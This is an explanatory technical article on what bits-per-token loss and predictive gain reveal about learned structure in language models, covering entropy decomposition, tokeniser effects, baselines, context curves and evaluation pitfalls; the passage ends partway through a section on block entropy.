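# Per-token predictive gain as evidence of learned structure in sequence models

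## What bits per token measure and what counts as structure

A sequence model is a program that takes the beginning of a sequence, usually a text, and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The best-known kind is the large language model, whose symbols are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the tokens that follow get higher probability. The usual score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token of a text, and lower is better. The score falls as the model is trained and as it has more of a text to work from. The predictive gain is the size of that fall, measured against some baseline.

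Many people take predictive gain as a sign that a model has learned structure. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, build a theory in which falling loss leads to new language skills. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the opposing view that models learn to predict well only by tallying surface patterns of words. They reject that view based on evidence from inside the models, not from the loss. Judging between these positions requires knowing what the bits measure and what "structure" means.

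### Surprisal, entropy and loss

If a model gives probability q to the token that occurs, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ q bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, and one the model was certain of has 0. Surprisal is also called code length, because a compression program can use the model's probabilities to encode a text in almost exactly as many bits as its total surprisal. Bits per token is the mean surprisal over a text. Training software reports the same quantity in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits.

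Suppose the text comes from a process with true probabilities p for the next token. The entropy of that token, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the average surprisal for a predictor that uses these true probabilities. Conditional entropy is the same average when the predictor also knows the preceding context. As the context grows without limit, conditional entropy approaches the entropy rate. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe this rate as the randomness that remains after accounting for correlations across longer and longer blocks of symbols.

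A real model has its own probabilities q, which differ from p. Its average surprisal is the cross-entropy, Σ p log₂(1/q), and this is the loss that training reduces. To split it, write log₂(1/q) as log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q), multiply by p and sum over the possible tokens:

loss = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q) = true conditional entropy + excess loss

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits per toss. A model that treats the coin as fair has a loss of exactly 1 bit per toss, so its excess loss is 0.119 bits.

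Only the second term depends on the model's probabilities. The first depends only on the source of the text and the amount of context the model can see, so training cannot change it once those are fixed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the split as an exact identity for any model and identifies the first term with the loss of the best possible predictor. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, write the same split separately for each context length, with an entropy term that depends only on the language and the context length.

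The identity holds on average over fresh text, but not necessarily over text the model was trained on. For example, a large model trained many times over on a record of a thousand fair coin tosses can approach 0 bits per toss on that record, but it will average no better than 1 bit per toss on the next thousand.

### How much of the loss is excess?

The excess, meaning the part of the loss that shrinks with more parameters and data, is usually a small part of the total. Arora and Goyal use the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, which gives the loss in nats as 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 for N parameters and D training tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is about 2.68 bits per token, of which the constant term accounts for 2.32 and the excess for 0.36. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten lowers the loss by under 7%, to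 about 2.50 bits, but halves the excess. Arora and Goyal think this explains why small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

Their example of pure excess comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. City councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess.

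Nobody has the true probabilities for ordinary text, and Arora and Goyal concede that the corpus alone cannot reveal how much of the loss on a given word is entropy and how much is excess. The constant in a scaling law is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the estimated excess can depend on that extrapolation. With 512 bytes of context, it extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte (total surprisal divided by the length of the text in bytes). The best score it found was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base; DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682. The DeepSeek model's excess is 0.089 bits per byte with the working floor, but about half that if the true floor is Kimi's score.

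An accurate model should be about as uncertain as the text is unpredictable, but a model's uncertainty can match its loss without either being close to the floor set by the text's entropy. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) expects an accurate model's loss to nearly match the entropy rate of the text it generates. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, made a related comparison on real text. At long contexts, the average entropy of the predicted distributions agreed closely with the mean code length in three of their four models and was systematically lower in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. They add that a good fit to the true distribution is only one possible reason for agreement. For example, a model that always assigns probability 1/2 to both 0 and 1 has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit per symbol on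 the sequence 010101…, even though the sequence has no entropy after the first symbol.

### Gain over training and gain over context

A gain needs a baseline: an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a shorter context, or a simpler model.

The test text and context length stay fixed during training, so subtracting the later loss from the earlier one cancels the entropy term. The gain therefore equals the fall in excess loss, even when the entropy is unknown, which makes a gain easier to interpret than a single loss value. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. After an initial drop in loss, the models' predictions nearly matched a strategy that uses only how often each symbol occurs. Later they moved to a strategy that uses which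 symbol follows which. Each drop in loss brought the model's distribution closer to the true one.

Over context, the weights stay fixed and the model sees more of the text. Improvement of this kind is in-context learning in the broad sense of *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), which runs from simple memory to complex adaptation. Here the entropy does not cancel:

gain from context = fall in conditional entropy + fall in excess loss

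An ideal predictor never does worse with more information, so the first term on the right is zero or positive, but the second can be negative. Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models at different context lengths and found that beyond a certain length, which increased with the amount of training data, even relevant extra context raised the validation loss. A flat curve may therefore mean that the text has no longer-range regularity, or that it does but the model cannot use it.

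Context can even make predictions worse from the first symbol. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) considers a network trained on sequences of coin tosses, each sequence from one of several biased coins. When the network is given tosses of a fair coin, its loss rises at first, because every head or tail shifts its prediction towards one of the biased coins from training.

### Three sources with known answers

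Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so it helps to consider sources whose entropy we can calculate exactly. Each source below emits only 0s and 1s.

A fair coin has a conditional entropy of 1 bit at every context length, so neither training nor context can produce any gain on fresh tosses.

An alternating sequence is either 0101… or 1010…, with the starting symbol chosen at random. The first symbol takes 1 bit to encode. It determines all the later symbols, so they take 0 bits. The average over n symbols is therefore 1/n bits per symbol, which approaches 0 as n grows.

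A two-state chain repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. Both symbols are equally common, so the first takes 1 bit to encode. After that, a repeat takes 0.152 bits and a flip takes 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits per symbol. *Local to Global* (2024) gives the general formula for a chain that leaves one state with probability p and the other with probability q. The average is [q h(p) + p h(q)]/(p + q), where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't improve the prediction.

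| Source | First symbol (bits) | Each later symbol (bits) | Largest gain from context (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain with flip probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

These are scores for an ideal predictor. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to every symbol scores 1 bit per symbol on all three sources, so its excess loss on the later symbols is 0, 1 and 0.531 bits respectively.

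A two-line program could reproduce the source with the best score in the table. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, point out that the entropy rate measures randomness and tells us little about organisation; many researchers would call both the coin and the periodic sequence simple, although the coin is perfectly unpredictable and the sequence perfectly predictable. The problem also arises with real text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexity (2 to the power of the bits per token) of a handful of generated continuations under the model OLMo2-13B. A continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed one with the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest.

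A high loss may come from a random source or from a bad model. *Attention with Markov* (2024) proves that single-layer transformers can have bad local minima on simple Markov chains if they use the same weights to read symbols in and to produce predictions. *Local to Global* shows that this happens only if the two flip probabilities sum to more than 1, and that at the bad minimum the model predicts only the overall frequency of each symbol. For example, a chain that flips with probability 0.9 has an entropy rate of 0.469 bits, but a model stuck at that minimum has a loss of 1 bit, the same as an ideal predictor of a fair coin. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) makes the general point that an inaccurate readout can have a high loss even when the available information fully determines the answer.

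Two sources can also share a floor and have little else in common. Crutchfield and Feldman describe one that behaves like a coin except that a 1 must follow every 0, and another that tosses a coin twice and then emits 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they agree. Both have an entropy rate of 2/3 bits per symbol. To predict the first, the last symbol is enough. To predict the second, one needs to know where the current group of three began, and some doubt about that survives even after many symbols. (Excess entropy, which sums the bits by which the ideal context curve lies above the entropy rate, does tell the two apart.)

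Scheibner and colleagues encountered the same limit with English. Their models needed clearly more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia, and the researchers could not determine whether this reflects poetry itself or how much of each genre was in the training data.

### Three things people call structure

Crutchfield and Feldman admit in their paper on structure that they use the term without defining it. In writing about language models, the word has at least three meanings, and many arguments switch between them.

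One kind of structure is regularity in the data, which belongs to the source and exists whether or not anything models it. A natural measure is redundancy, the number of bits by which the entropy rate falls short of the maximum for the alphabet. The fair coin has none, the coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.119 bits, and the chain has 0.531 bits. The biased coin counts as structured in this sense even though its tosses are independent.

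Another is the information that training has put into the model's weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measuring it by epiplexity, the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a compute limit. A file of randomly generated keys has high entropy but offers almost nothing to learn. Highly repetitive code also offers little to learn, but its entropy is low. A simple source can still require a large model. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero used the short rules of a board game and an algorithm that is easy to describe to train a large network that played better than any human. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the information is useful for a particular task.

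In the strongest sense, structure is an internal mechanism that tracks whatever generates the data. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out conditions for such a mechanism. The world produces data, and the network computes an internal state from them. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers a simplified description of the world from that state. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer's sentiment was positive or negative.

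Two restrictions keep the definition from being trivial. The function that reads the internal state must be simple, since a complicated one could compute the world model's state itself. For the world model to count as learned, an equally simple function must also fail when applied to the raw input. The two-state chain doesn't meet the second restriction because its state is the last symbol, so a network can predict the chain perfectly without having learned a world model in this sense. The source that compares pairs of tosses is a better test, because no single symbol reveals the position within the group of three.

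Accurate prediction is also not enough to show that a model has learned structure. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table from move sequences to positions would predict tic-tac-toe boards without error, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

### What "understanding" adds

*Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that there was no widely agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to. He was still comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent. Without such a test, the useful approach is to ask what a system that understands should be able to do that a system that only predicts well might not.

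Learned structure should transfer. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, which lets someone cope with new circumstances and predict what would happen if the facts were different. Low loss on text from the training distribution does not test either ability.

Its answers should also be consistent. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), somebody who understands what a haiku is can define one, write one on any topic, and tell haikus from other poems. A few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding, because examiners choose questions that a person without the concept would get wrong. The same questions may not work for a model. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found language models that did well on benchmarks but gave conceptually inconsistent answers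 under more controlled conditions. Newer models may well do better on that test, but the result shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

A model that has learned a structure should also behave correctly in rare cases, but an average can hide failures there. If a sentence like Winograd's comes up once in 2,000 tokens and the model loses a full bit on it every time, its bits per token rise by only 0.0005. Arora and Goyal partly answer this concern by arguing that a model that cannot resolve pronouns will also mispredict the words around them, and that ambiguous pronouns are common, so the losses add up. That seems right for common skills, but it doesn't help with a rule that matters once in a million tokens.

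### The inference, step by step

The argument from predictive gain to learned structure has five steps. Each step relies on the ones before it but does not follow automatically from them.

1. The number fell. Mean surprisal is lower than at the stated baseline.
2. The fall is real. The two measurements used the same text and the same unit, and the difference exceeds the noise. A new tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) can change bits per token with no change in how well the model predicts the text.
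3. The fall comes from regularity in the text. The thousand memorised coin tosses fail here: the score drops to almost nothing, and there was no regularity to find.
4. The regularity is general. It holds beyond the passage or the training set in which the model picked it up. A model that lowers its loss by repeating a phrase from earlier in the same document has exploited a real regularity, though perhaps one that is of no use anywhere else.
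5. The model represents its source. Some internal state tracks what generates the text, and the predictions depend on that state. Loss figures cannot establish this by themselves, because a large enough lookup table would produce the same figures. Beckmann and Queloz put the difficulty down to the training objective, which rewards correct prediction and leaves open how the model arrives at it.

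## Making the numbers comparable across models and texts

The second step of the argument is to show that the fall is real. For this, the researcher needs two measurements that differ only in what is being tested. The researcher chooses the test text, the unit, the amount of context, the baseline and a way to estimate the error, in that order. Making any of these choices carelessly can change the figure by more than the gain itself.

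### Held-out text

The model must not have trained on the test text, or it may score well from memory, as with the thousand coin tosses.

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf in March and April 2026. Participants had ten minutes on eight GPUs to train a language model that fitted into 16 MB together with its code, and the score was bits per byte on a fixed validation set. The best verified score before the deadline was 1.058. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected 1,478 submissions with a valid score and excluded 48 that scored below 0.9 because they suspected that validation text had leaked into training.

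Overlap is harder to spot when the training data covers much of the web. The usual remedy is to test on text published after the training cutoff, the last date the training data covers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's original LLaMA with its successor, Llama 2, on text sorted by date. The two had similar scores on text from October 2017 to January 2020, which both training sets covered. On later text, the original LLaMA quickly got worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff in September 2022. The paper takes this as confirmation that training data contaminates existing evaluations. However, part of the decline may occur because newer text contains names and events that the older model could not have learned about.

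*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) proposes a way to measure how much a benchmark overlaps with a model's training data. The method compares the model's perplexity on the benchmark with its perplexity on two collections, one of text that was probably in the training data and one of text written after the model's release. Both collections must match the benchmark in source, format and length.

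In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collect new text for every round of testing. Their July 2026 round had 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including fiction, news, scientific papers and code. They removed near-duplicates and samples that were too short or garbled, then cut each remaining sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenisers, so that all 80 models were tested on the same text. They caution that a recently published text can still contain passages from a model's training data. For example, a news article from last week can quote a speech from 1963.

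The kind of text matters as much as its date. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored the equivalent of 0.73 bits per byte on the English fiction in this round and 0.25 on the C++ code. The ranking of models can also change with the kind of text. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base beat Gemma-4-31B on mathematics and computer science papers but lost to it on fiction and news.

### The unit

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token. Dividing by ln 2 gives 2.885 bits per token. If the tokeniser averages 4.79 characters per token, the loss is 2.885 / 4.79 = 0.602 bits per character. A second model that predicts the same text equally well, but whose tokeniser averages 4.0 characters per token, has a loss of 0.602 × 4.0 = 2.41 bits per token, which is 16% lower than the first model's.

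The number of characters or bytes per token has to be measured on the test text itself. Scheibner and colleagues measured an average of 4.79 characters per token for the model OLMo 2 1B on C4, a large collection of web pages. On a collection of poems, the same tokeniser averaged 3.93, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token there would be 0.734 bits per character. The tokeniser in *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) averaged 3.92 bytes per token on web text and 2.82 on mathematical text, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 0.74 bits per byte on the web text and 1.02 on the mathematics.

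Bits per byte is now the standard unit for comparing models with different tokenisers. The bytes are those of the text in UTF-8, an encoding that stores a plain Latin letter in one byte and other characters in up to four:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2)

*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to 18,523 held-out documents that the developers of OLMo 3 used to monitor training. Bits and bytes should each be summed across documents before dividing. For example, a 100-byte document at 2 bits per byte and a 900-byte document at 1 bit per byte have an average score of 1.5, but their combined total is 1,100 bits for 1,000 bytes, or 1.1 bits per byte.

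### What a new tokeniser changes

Longer tokens carry more information, so each takes more bits to encode. In Parameter Golf, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes per token and one of 8,192 tokens about 3.7. Two models that both score 1.1 bits per byte would have 2.64 bits per token with the small vocabulary and 4.07 with the large one. Measuring in bits per byte removes this difference, because the number of bytes depends only on the text.

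Converting to bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models that give each of the V tokens in their vocabulary the same probability, and so need log₂ V bits per token. With the two Parameter Golf vocabularies, dividing bits per token by bytes per token gives 10 / 2.4 = 4.17 bits per byte for the small one and 13 / 3.7 = 3.51 for the large one. The scores differ, although neither model has learned anything, because byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary, merges common strings into single tokens. Even a uniform model therefore gives common strings more probability than rare ones. If the tokeniser cut the text into blocks of equal length, every such untrained model would score 8 bits per byte.

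On English web text, the untrained score was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. For four other kinds of text, the best size ranged from 504 (Hindi) to 117,000 (Russian). Two published tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte; one of them allows tokens to span several words.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best expected score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Suppose the text comes from the distribution of untrained model A, and untrained model B has a different tokeniser. A third model could use A's tokeniser but copy B's predictions. A must have a better expected score than the third model, because A is the true distribution. The third model must tie with B, because their predictions are identical. A therefore scores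 better than B, so the untrained models do not tie.

Untrained models with different vocabularies can have different scores in bits per byte. Measuring each model's gain over its own untrained score starts them all at zero, but then two models that predict the text equally well can get different gains. If models with the two Parameter Golf vocabularies both reached 1.1 bits per byte after training, their gains would be 3.07 and 2.41. Bits per byte is the right measure for comparing how compactly each model and tokeniser encode the text, while the gain is the right measure of how far training moved each model.

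The same paper also examines models that another researcher had made by training one 24-layer architecture with 85 tokenisers on the same documents in the same order. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 for a grammar test to −0.30 for a mathematics test. The correlation would be strongly negative if models that needed fewer bits also answered better. The benchmark scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the least noisy benchmark also had the weakest correlation. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that better compression correlated strongly with higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, across released models. Both results can be right, because larger models tend to improve on both measures, whereas a new tokeniser can change the number of bits needed to encode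 an answer without changing which answer the model ranks highest.

A smaller problem is that a string can usually be split into tokens in several ways. Its true probability is the sum over all of them, but standard practice counts only the split that the tokeniser produces. If a model gives "the" probability 0.50 as one token and 0.01 as "t" followed by "he", the standard score is 1 bit and the true score is 0.97. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that counting the other splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more on text with long, complex words. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), counting them lowered perplexity by at most 1.9% on English scientific abstracts, which is under 0.03 bits per word. The correction matters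 only when the claimed gain is about as small.

Comparisons need a stated rule for counting special tokens. An end-of-document token takes bits to encode but adds no bytes to the text. If it takes 10 bits, it adds 0.01 bits per byte to a 1,000-byte document and 0.1 to a 100-byte one.

Bits per byte is misleading for comparisons across languages. Khmer characters take three bytes each, so a Khmer sentence gets a lower (better) score than an English one with the same number of characters and the same total surprisal. Chinese has the opposite problem, because a Chinese translation uses so few characters that it is usually shorter in bytes too. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages from a parallel corpus, in which every language has the same content. Languages that needed more bytes for this content scored better in bits per byte (rank correlation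 −0.94), and Chinese scored worst. The undivided total surprisal of each sentence showed no significant correlation with length. The paper recommends comparing languages by this total, using texts that are translations of one another.

### How much context each token gets

Evaluation software has to cut long texts into windows. The simplest method scores separate blocks. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the first token in each block has no context and the average token has about 512 tokens. A sliding window of the same length moves forward a little at a time and scores only the new tokens. With a stride of 64, every token after the first window has at least 960 tokens of context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the score in the Parameter Golf contest by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model, but required 16 times as much computation. By comparison, work during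 the contest's last eight days lowered the best verified score by only 0.007 bits per byte.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticises the common practice of truncating text that exceeds a model's context window, because this biases comparisons between models with different window sizes. Its less compute-intensive alternative is to move the window forward by a quarter of its length at a time, which gives the scored tokens about seven-eighths of the full context on average.

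The length of the window also affects which model looks better. In *SkyLadder* (2025), models trained with shorter windows had lower perplexity on short sequences, so a test with 512 tokens of context favours them. Windows with the same number of tokens can also hold different amounts of text. With the two Parameter Golf vocabularies, 1,024 tokens hold about 2,460 and 3,790 bytes. When tokenisers differ, fixing the context in bytes or characters is fairer.

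Mistakes at document boundaries are easy to miss. Late in the contest, participants found that the evaluation code was off by one position at the marker that begins a document, which had biased the scores of documents starting near the edge of a block. Leaving out short documents also changes the measured loss. Badger and Neligeorge report a loss of 2.515 nats per token for one model on all samples and 2.549 on only those that filled the window. That difference is about half the improvement from increasing the model's training data from 13.1 to 32.8 billion tokens.

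### The baseline

The size of a gain depends on what the baseline already predicts. A uniform baseline gives every token the same probability, so the gain over it includes the benefit of learning that "e" is more common than "z". A unigram baseline uses the frequency of each token, so the gain over it comes from using context. An n-gram baseline also counts which tokens follow the last few, which leaves only the gain from longer or more abstract patterns. A standard compressor such as gzip uses strings that recur within the file. The gain over an earlier checkpoint measures what the model has learned since.

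*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports results for several compressors on enwik8, a 100 MB extract from Wikipedia. Tacconelli's own system, also called Nacrith, combines a 135-million-parameter language model with an n-gram model and scores 0.939 bits per byte.

| Baseline on enwik8 | Bits per byte | Nacrith's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 256 byte values | 8 | 7.06 |
| gzip | 2.916 | 1.98 |
| bzip2 | 2.321 | 1.38 |
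| xz | 1.989 | 1.05 |
| CMIX | about 1.17 | 0.23 |

The gain over gzip is more than eight times the gain over CMIX, a far slower compressor that mixes the predictions of some 2,000 models. The gain over CMIX also depends on the length of the text. On *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (152 KB), CMIX scores 1.63 and Nacrith 0.918, a gain of 0.71. CMIX has to learn English from the file it is compressing, and a short book contains little text to learn from, while Nacrith's language model is already trained. That model may also have seen both texts in training, and the 11.7 MB compressed file does not include its weights, which take up about 500 MB.

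A compressed file can also be larger than the model's surprisal implies. Tacconelli found that a common way of rounding probabilities wasted about 2 bits per token with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and that finer rounding reduced the waste to 0.004 bits. When the baseline is a model, comparing surprisal directly is safer.

The contrast is even larger for Badger and Neligeorge's model, which has a loss of 2.515 nats, or 3.63 bits, per token. A uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens has a loss of about 13 bits, so the model's gain over that baseline is about 9.4 bits. Its gain over the same kind of model trained on 13.1 billion tokens is 0.094 bits, about a hundredth as much.

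A baseline that varies with the tokeniser can also mislead comparisons of vocabulary size. Some studies score each model by its gain per token over a unigram model with the same tokeniser. One such study justified this by the score's correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced that correlation to the mixture of model sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. After they subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation was 0.057. Bits per character was always best with the largest vocabulary tested (96,256 tokens), while the gain over unigrams was best with vocabularies of between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

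The choice of comparison group matters in the same way. Parameter Golf entries that used GPTQ, a method for storing weights in fewer bits, scored on average 0.155 bits per byte better than those that did not. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 bits per byte, the advantage disappeared, because nearly all strong entries used GPTQ and most entries without it were weak early ones. Entries that mixed in an n-gram model that falls back on shorter contexts kept an advantage of 0.080 bits per byte even among strong entries. This is only a correlation, and participants reported most of the scores themselves, but it suggests that a small neural model can beat an n-gram model on average and still miss patterns that the n-gram model captures.

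### Reporting the uncertainty

Tokens in the same document share a topic and a style, so they are not independent observations. The error bar should therefore come from resampling whole documents. Scheibner and colleagues similarly estimated their errors from the variation between random subsets of up to tens of thousands of text strings. For a gain, one should compute the difference between the two models' scores on each document before resampling. Suppose an earlier checkpoint scores 0.50, 0.80 and 1.10 bits per byte on three documents and a later one scores 0.48, 0.77 and 1.07. Each checkpoint's scores differ by up to about 0.6 between documents, but the gain is 0.02 or 0.03 on every document. Resampling documents doesn't capture the variation between training runs, and measuring that variation requires training the model more than once.

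Other errors do not shrink with more text, and they matter most when a researcher uses a score to estimate the entropy of the language itself. A model's average surprisal on fresh text is an upper bound on that entropy, so better models give a tighter bound. *LLMZip* (2023) cites an older bound of 1.3 bits per character, which Cover and King obtained by having people bet on the next letter. Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on excerpts from the Pile, a mixed corpus.

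The bound holds only if the score includes all the information the model receives. Badger and Neligeorge tested models in which an encoder reads the whole passage, including later tokens, and passes a summary to the part that predicts. One model had a loss of 0.3 nats per token, but its summary added another 5.54 nats per token. The total of 5.84 was more than twice an ordinary model's 2.6.

Estimates that count how often each symbol follows each context can instead be too low. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) extrapolated from contexts of up to six symbols to infinite length and estimated 0.716 bits per word for written English. At about six characters per word, including the space, that is 0.12 bits per character, less than a quarter of the Llama figure. The likely cause is a shortage of data, which Scharringhausen acknowledges. In a corpus of 11.5 million words,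 many long contexts occur only once, so whatever follows them looks certain and the estimated entropy falls towards zero. For text that language models generated at the most random setting, the extrapolated entropy was negative, which is impossible.

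## Measuring how prediction improves with more context

In 1951 Claude Shannon studied how predictable English becomes as context grows. He had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it, and used their guesses to set bounds on the conditional entropy. He thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters at roughly 1 bit per character, compared with 4.75 bits for random strings of 26 letters and a space.

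The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg drew a different conclusion from the same data in 1990. He replotted Shannon's graph with logarithmic axes and saw a dozen points lying roughly on a straight line, according to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011). He conjectured that the total entropy of n characters of text grows in proportion to √n. In that case, a character with 10,000 others before it would need a tenth as many bits as one with 100 before it, and the entropy rate would be zero. Shannon was not convinced of any particular formula, according to *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law*. Later researchers fitted a more general formula, which allows a positive entropy rate, and again found an exponent near 1/2 for text, but about 1/4 for classical music.

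Both conclusions could fit the data because it covered only short contexts. Researchers later had computer programs do the guessing, but *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) notes that a predictor Schürmann and Grassberger built in the 1990s also relied on very short contexts. Language models can use thousands of characters of context, so researchers can now measure much more of the curve.

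### Plotting a context curve

A context curve plots mean surprisal against the amount of preceding text given to the model. The context axis is usually logarithmic, because going from 10 tokens to 20 tends to lower surprisal far more than going from 1,010 to 1,020.

Researchers can collect the points with little compute by measuring loss by position. They run the model once over many texts of, say, 4,096 tokens and average the surprisal at each position. One run gives the whole curve, but each point comes from different tokens. Position 5 of a web page may fall in a headline and position 3,000 in a list of comments. If the later parts of documents are easier to predict for reasons other than the added context, the curve falls even where extra context doesn't help. Short documents also have to be left out, or the left end of the curve will average over all documents and the right end over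 only long ones. The token-loss difference (loss at an early position minus loss at a late one) uses just two points from such a curve and has the same weaknesses.

The more careful method keeps the target tokens the same and changes only the context. The model predicts each target from the previous 3 tokens, then the previous 30, then the previous 300. Each average covers the same targets, so differences in their difficulty don't affect the comparison. However, this method takes many more runs.

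In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) measured the entropy of three models' predictions, rather than their surprisal, with 3 to 600 tokens of context. In the main measurements, Shim slid a window along the opening of a book, so the targets shifted from tokens 4 to 1,003 with the shortest context to tokens 601 to 1,600 with the longest. In a separate check on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Shim used the same three blocks of 1,000 targets for both context lengths. The mean entropy of Meta's Llama 3.3 in each block was between 11.56 and 11.74 bits with 3 tokens of context, and between 0.12 and 0.13 bits with 600. The targets' position in the text therefore made little difference to the fall of more than 11 bits. It could still explain small changes at long context lengths, such as the model's rise from 0.109 bits at 300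 tokens to 0.116 at 600 in the main measurements.

Llama 3.3's uncertainty on *Alice* was 0.12 bits per token, which is suspiciously low for a novel. Shim takes this as strong evidence that the model had memorised the book. On Kant's *Critique of Judgement*, the same model still had 1.53 bits of uncertainty at 600 tokens. Joyce's *Ulysses*, at 0.22 bits, looks almost as memorised as *Alice*, although Shim doesn't single it out. A model needs only a short context to identify a passage it has memorised, and can then recite the rest. This makes the curve fall steeply, but the fall is little evidence of anything about the language.

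The left end of the curve also needs careful interpretation, because a shortened context often begins mid-sentence. Given 3 tokens of *Alice*, Llama 3.3 had about twice the uncertainty of two models roughly a ninth of its size. Shim attributes this to the larger model considering a broader range of continuations. The larger model may also handle fragments badly, which would exaggerate its gain from context.

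A shuffled-context control can help show what in the added context was useful, which a falling curve alone doesn't show. Suppose a model's surprisal is 3.30 bits with the last 100 tokens and 3.00 bits with the last 1,000. The researcher leaves the last 100 tokens alone and shuffles the 900 before them. If the surprisal is now 3.12 bits, then 0.18 bits of the 0.30-bit gain depend only on which tokens occurred, and the other 0.12 bits depend on their order. Another control replaces the 900 tokens with a passage from an unrelated document. The surprisal should go back to about 3.30 bits. If it stays lower, some of the gain came from having a longer input or from general features of text, not from the original document.

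The shuffled control tends to overstate the importance of order. Scrambled text is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail to use the information that survives the scrambling. Shuffling whole sentences is less disruptive because each sentence stays intact.

### Block entropy and its differences

Crutchfield and Feldman give a scheme for describing the curve of an ideal predictor. It starts with the block entropy H(L), the entropy of a block of L consecutive symbols, with H(0) = 0. Differences and a sum then give three more quantities:

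- The first difference, h(L) = H(L) − H(L−1), is the entropy of a symbol given the L−1 symbols before it. It is the height of the ideal context curve, and it falls towards the entropy rate h.
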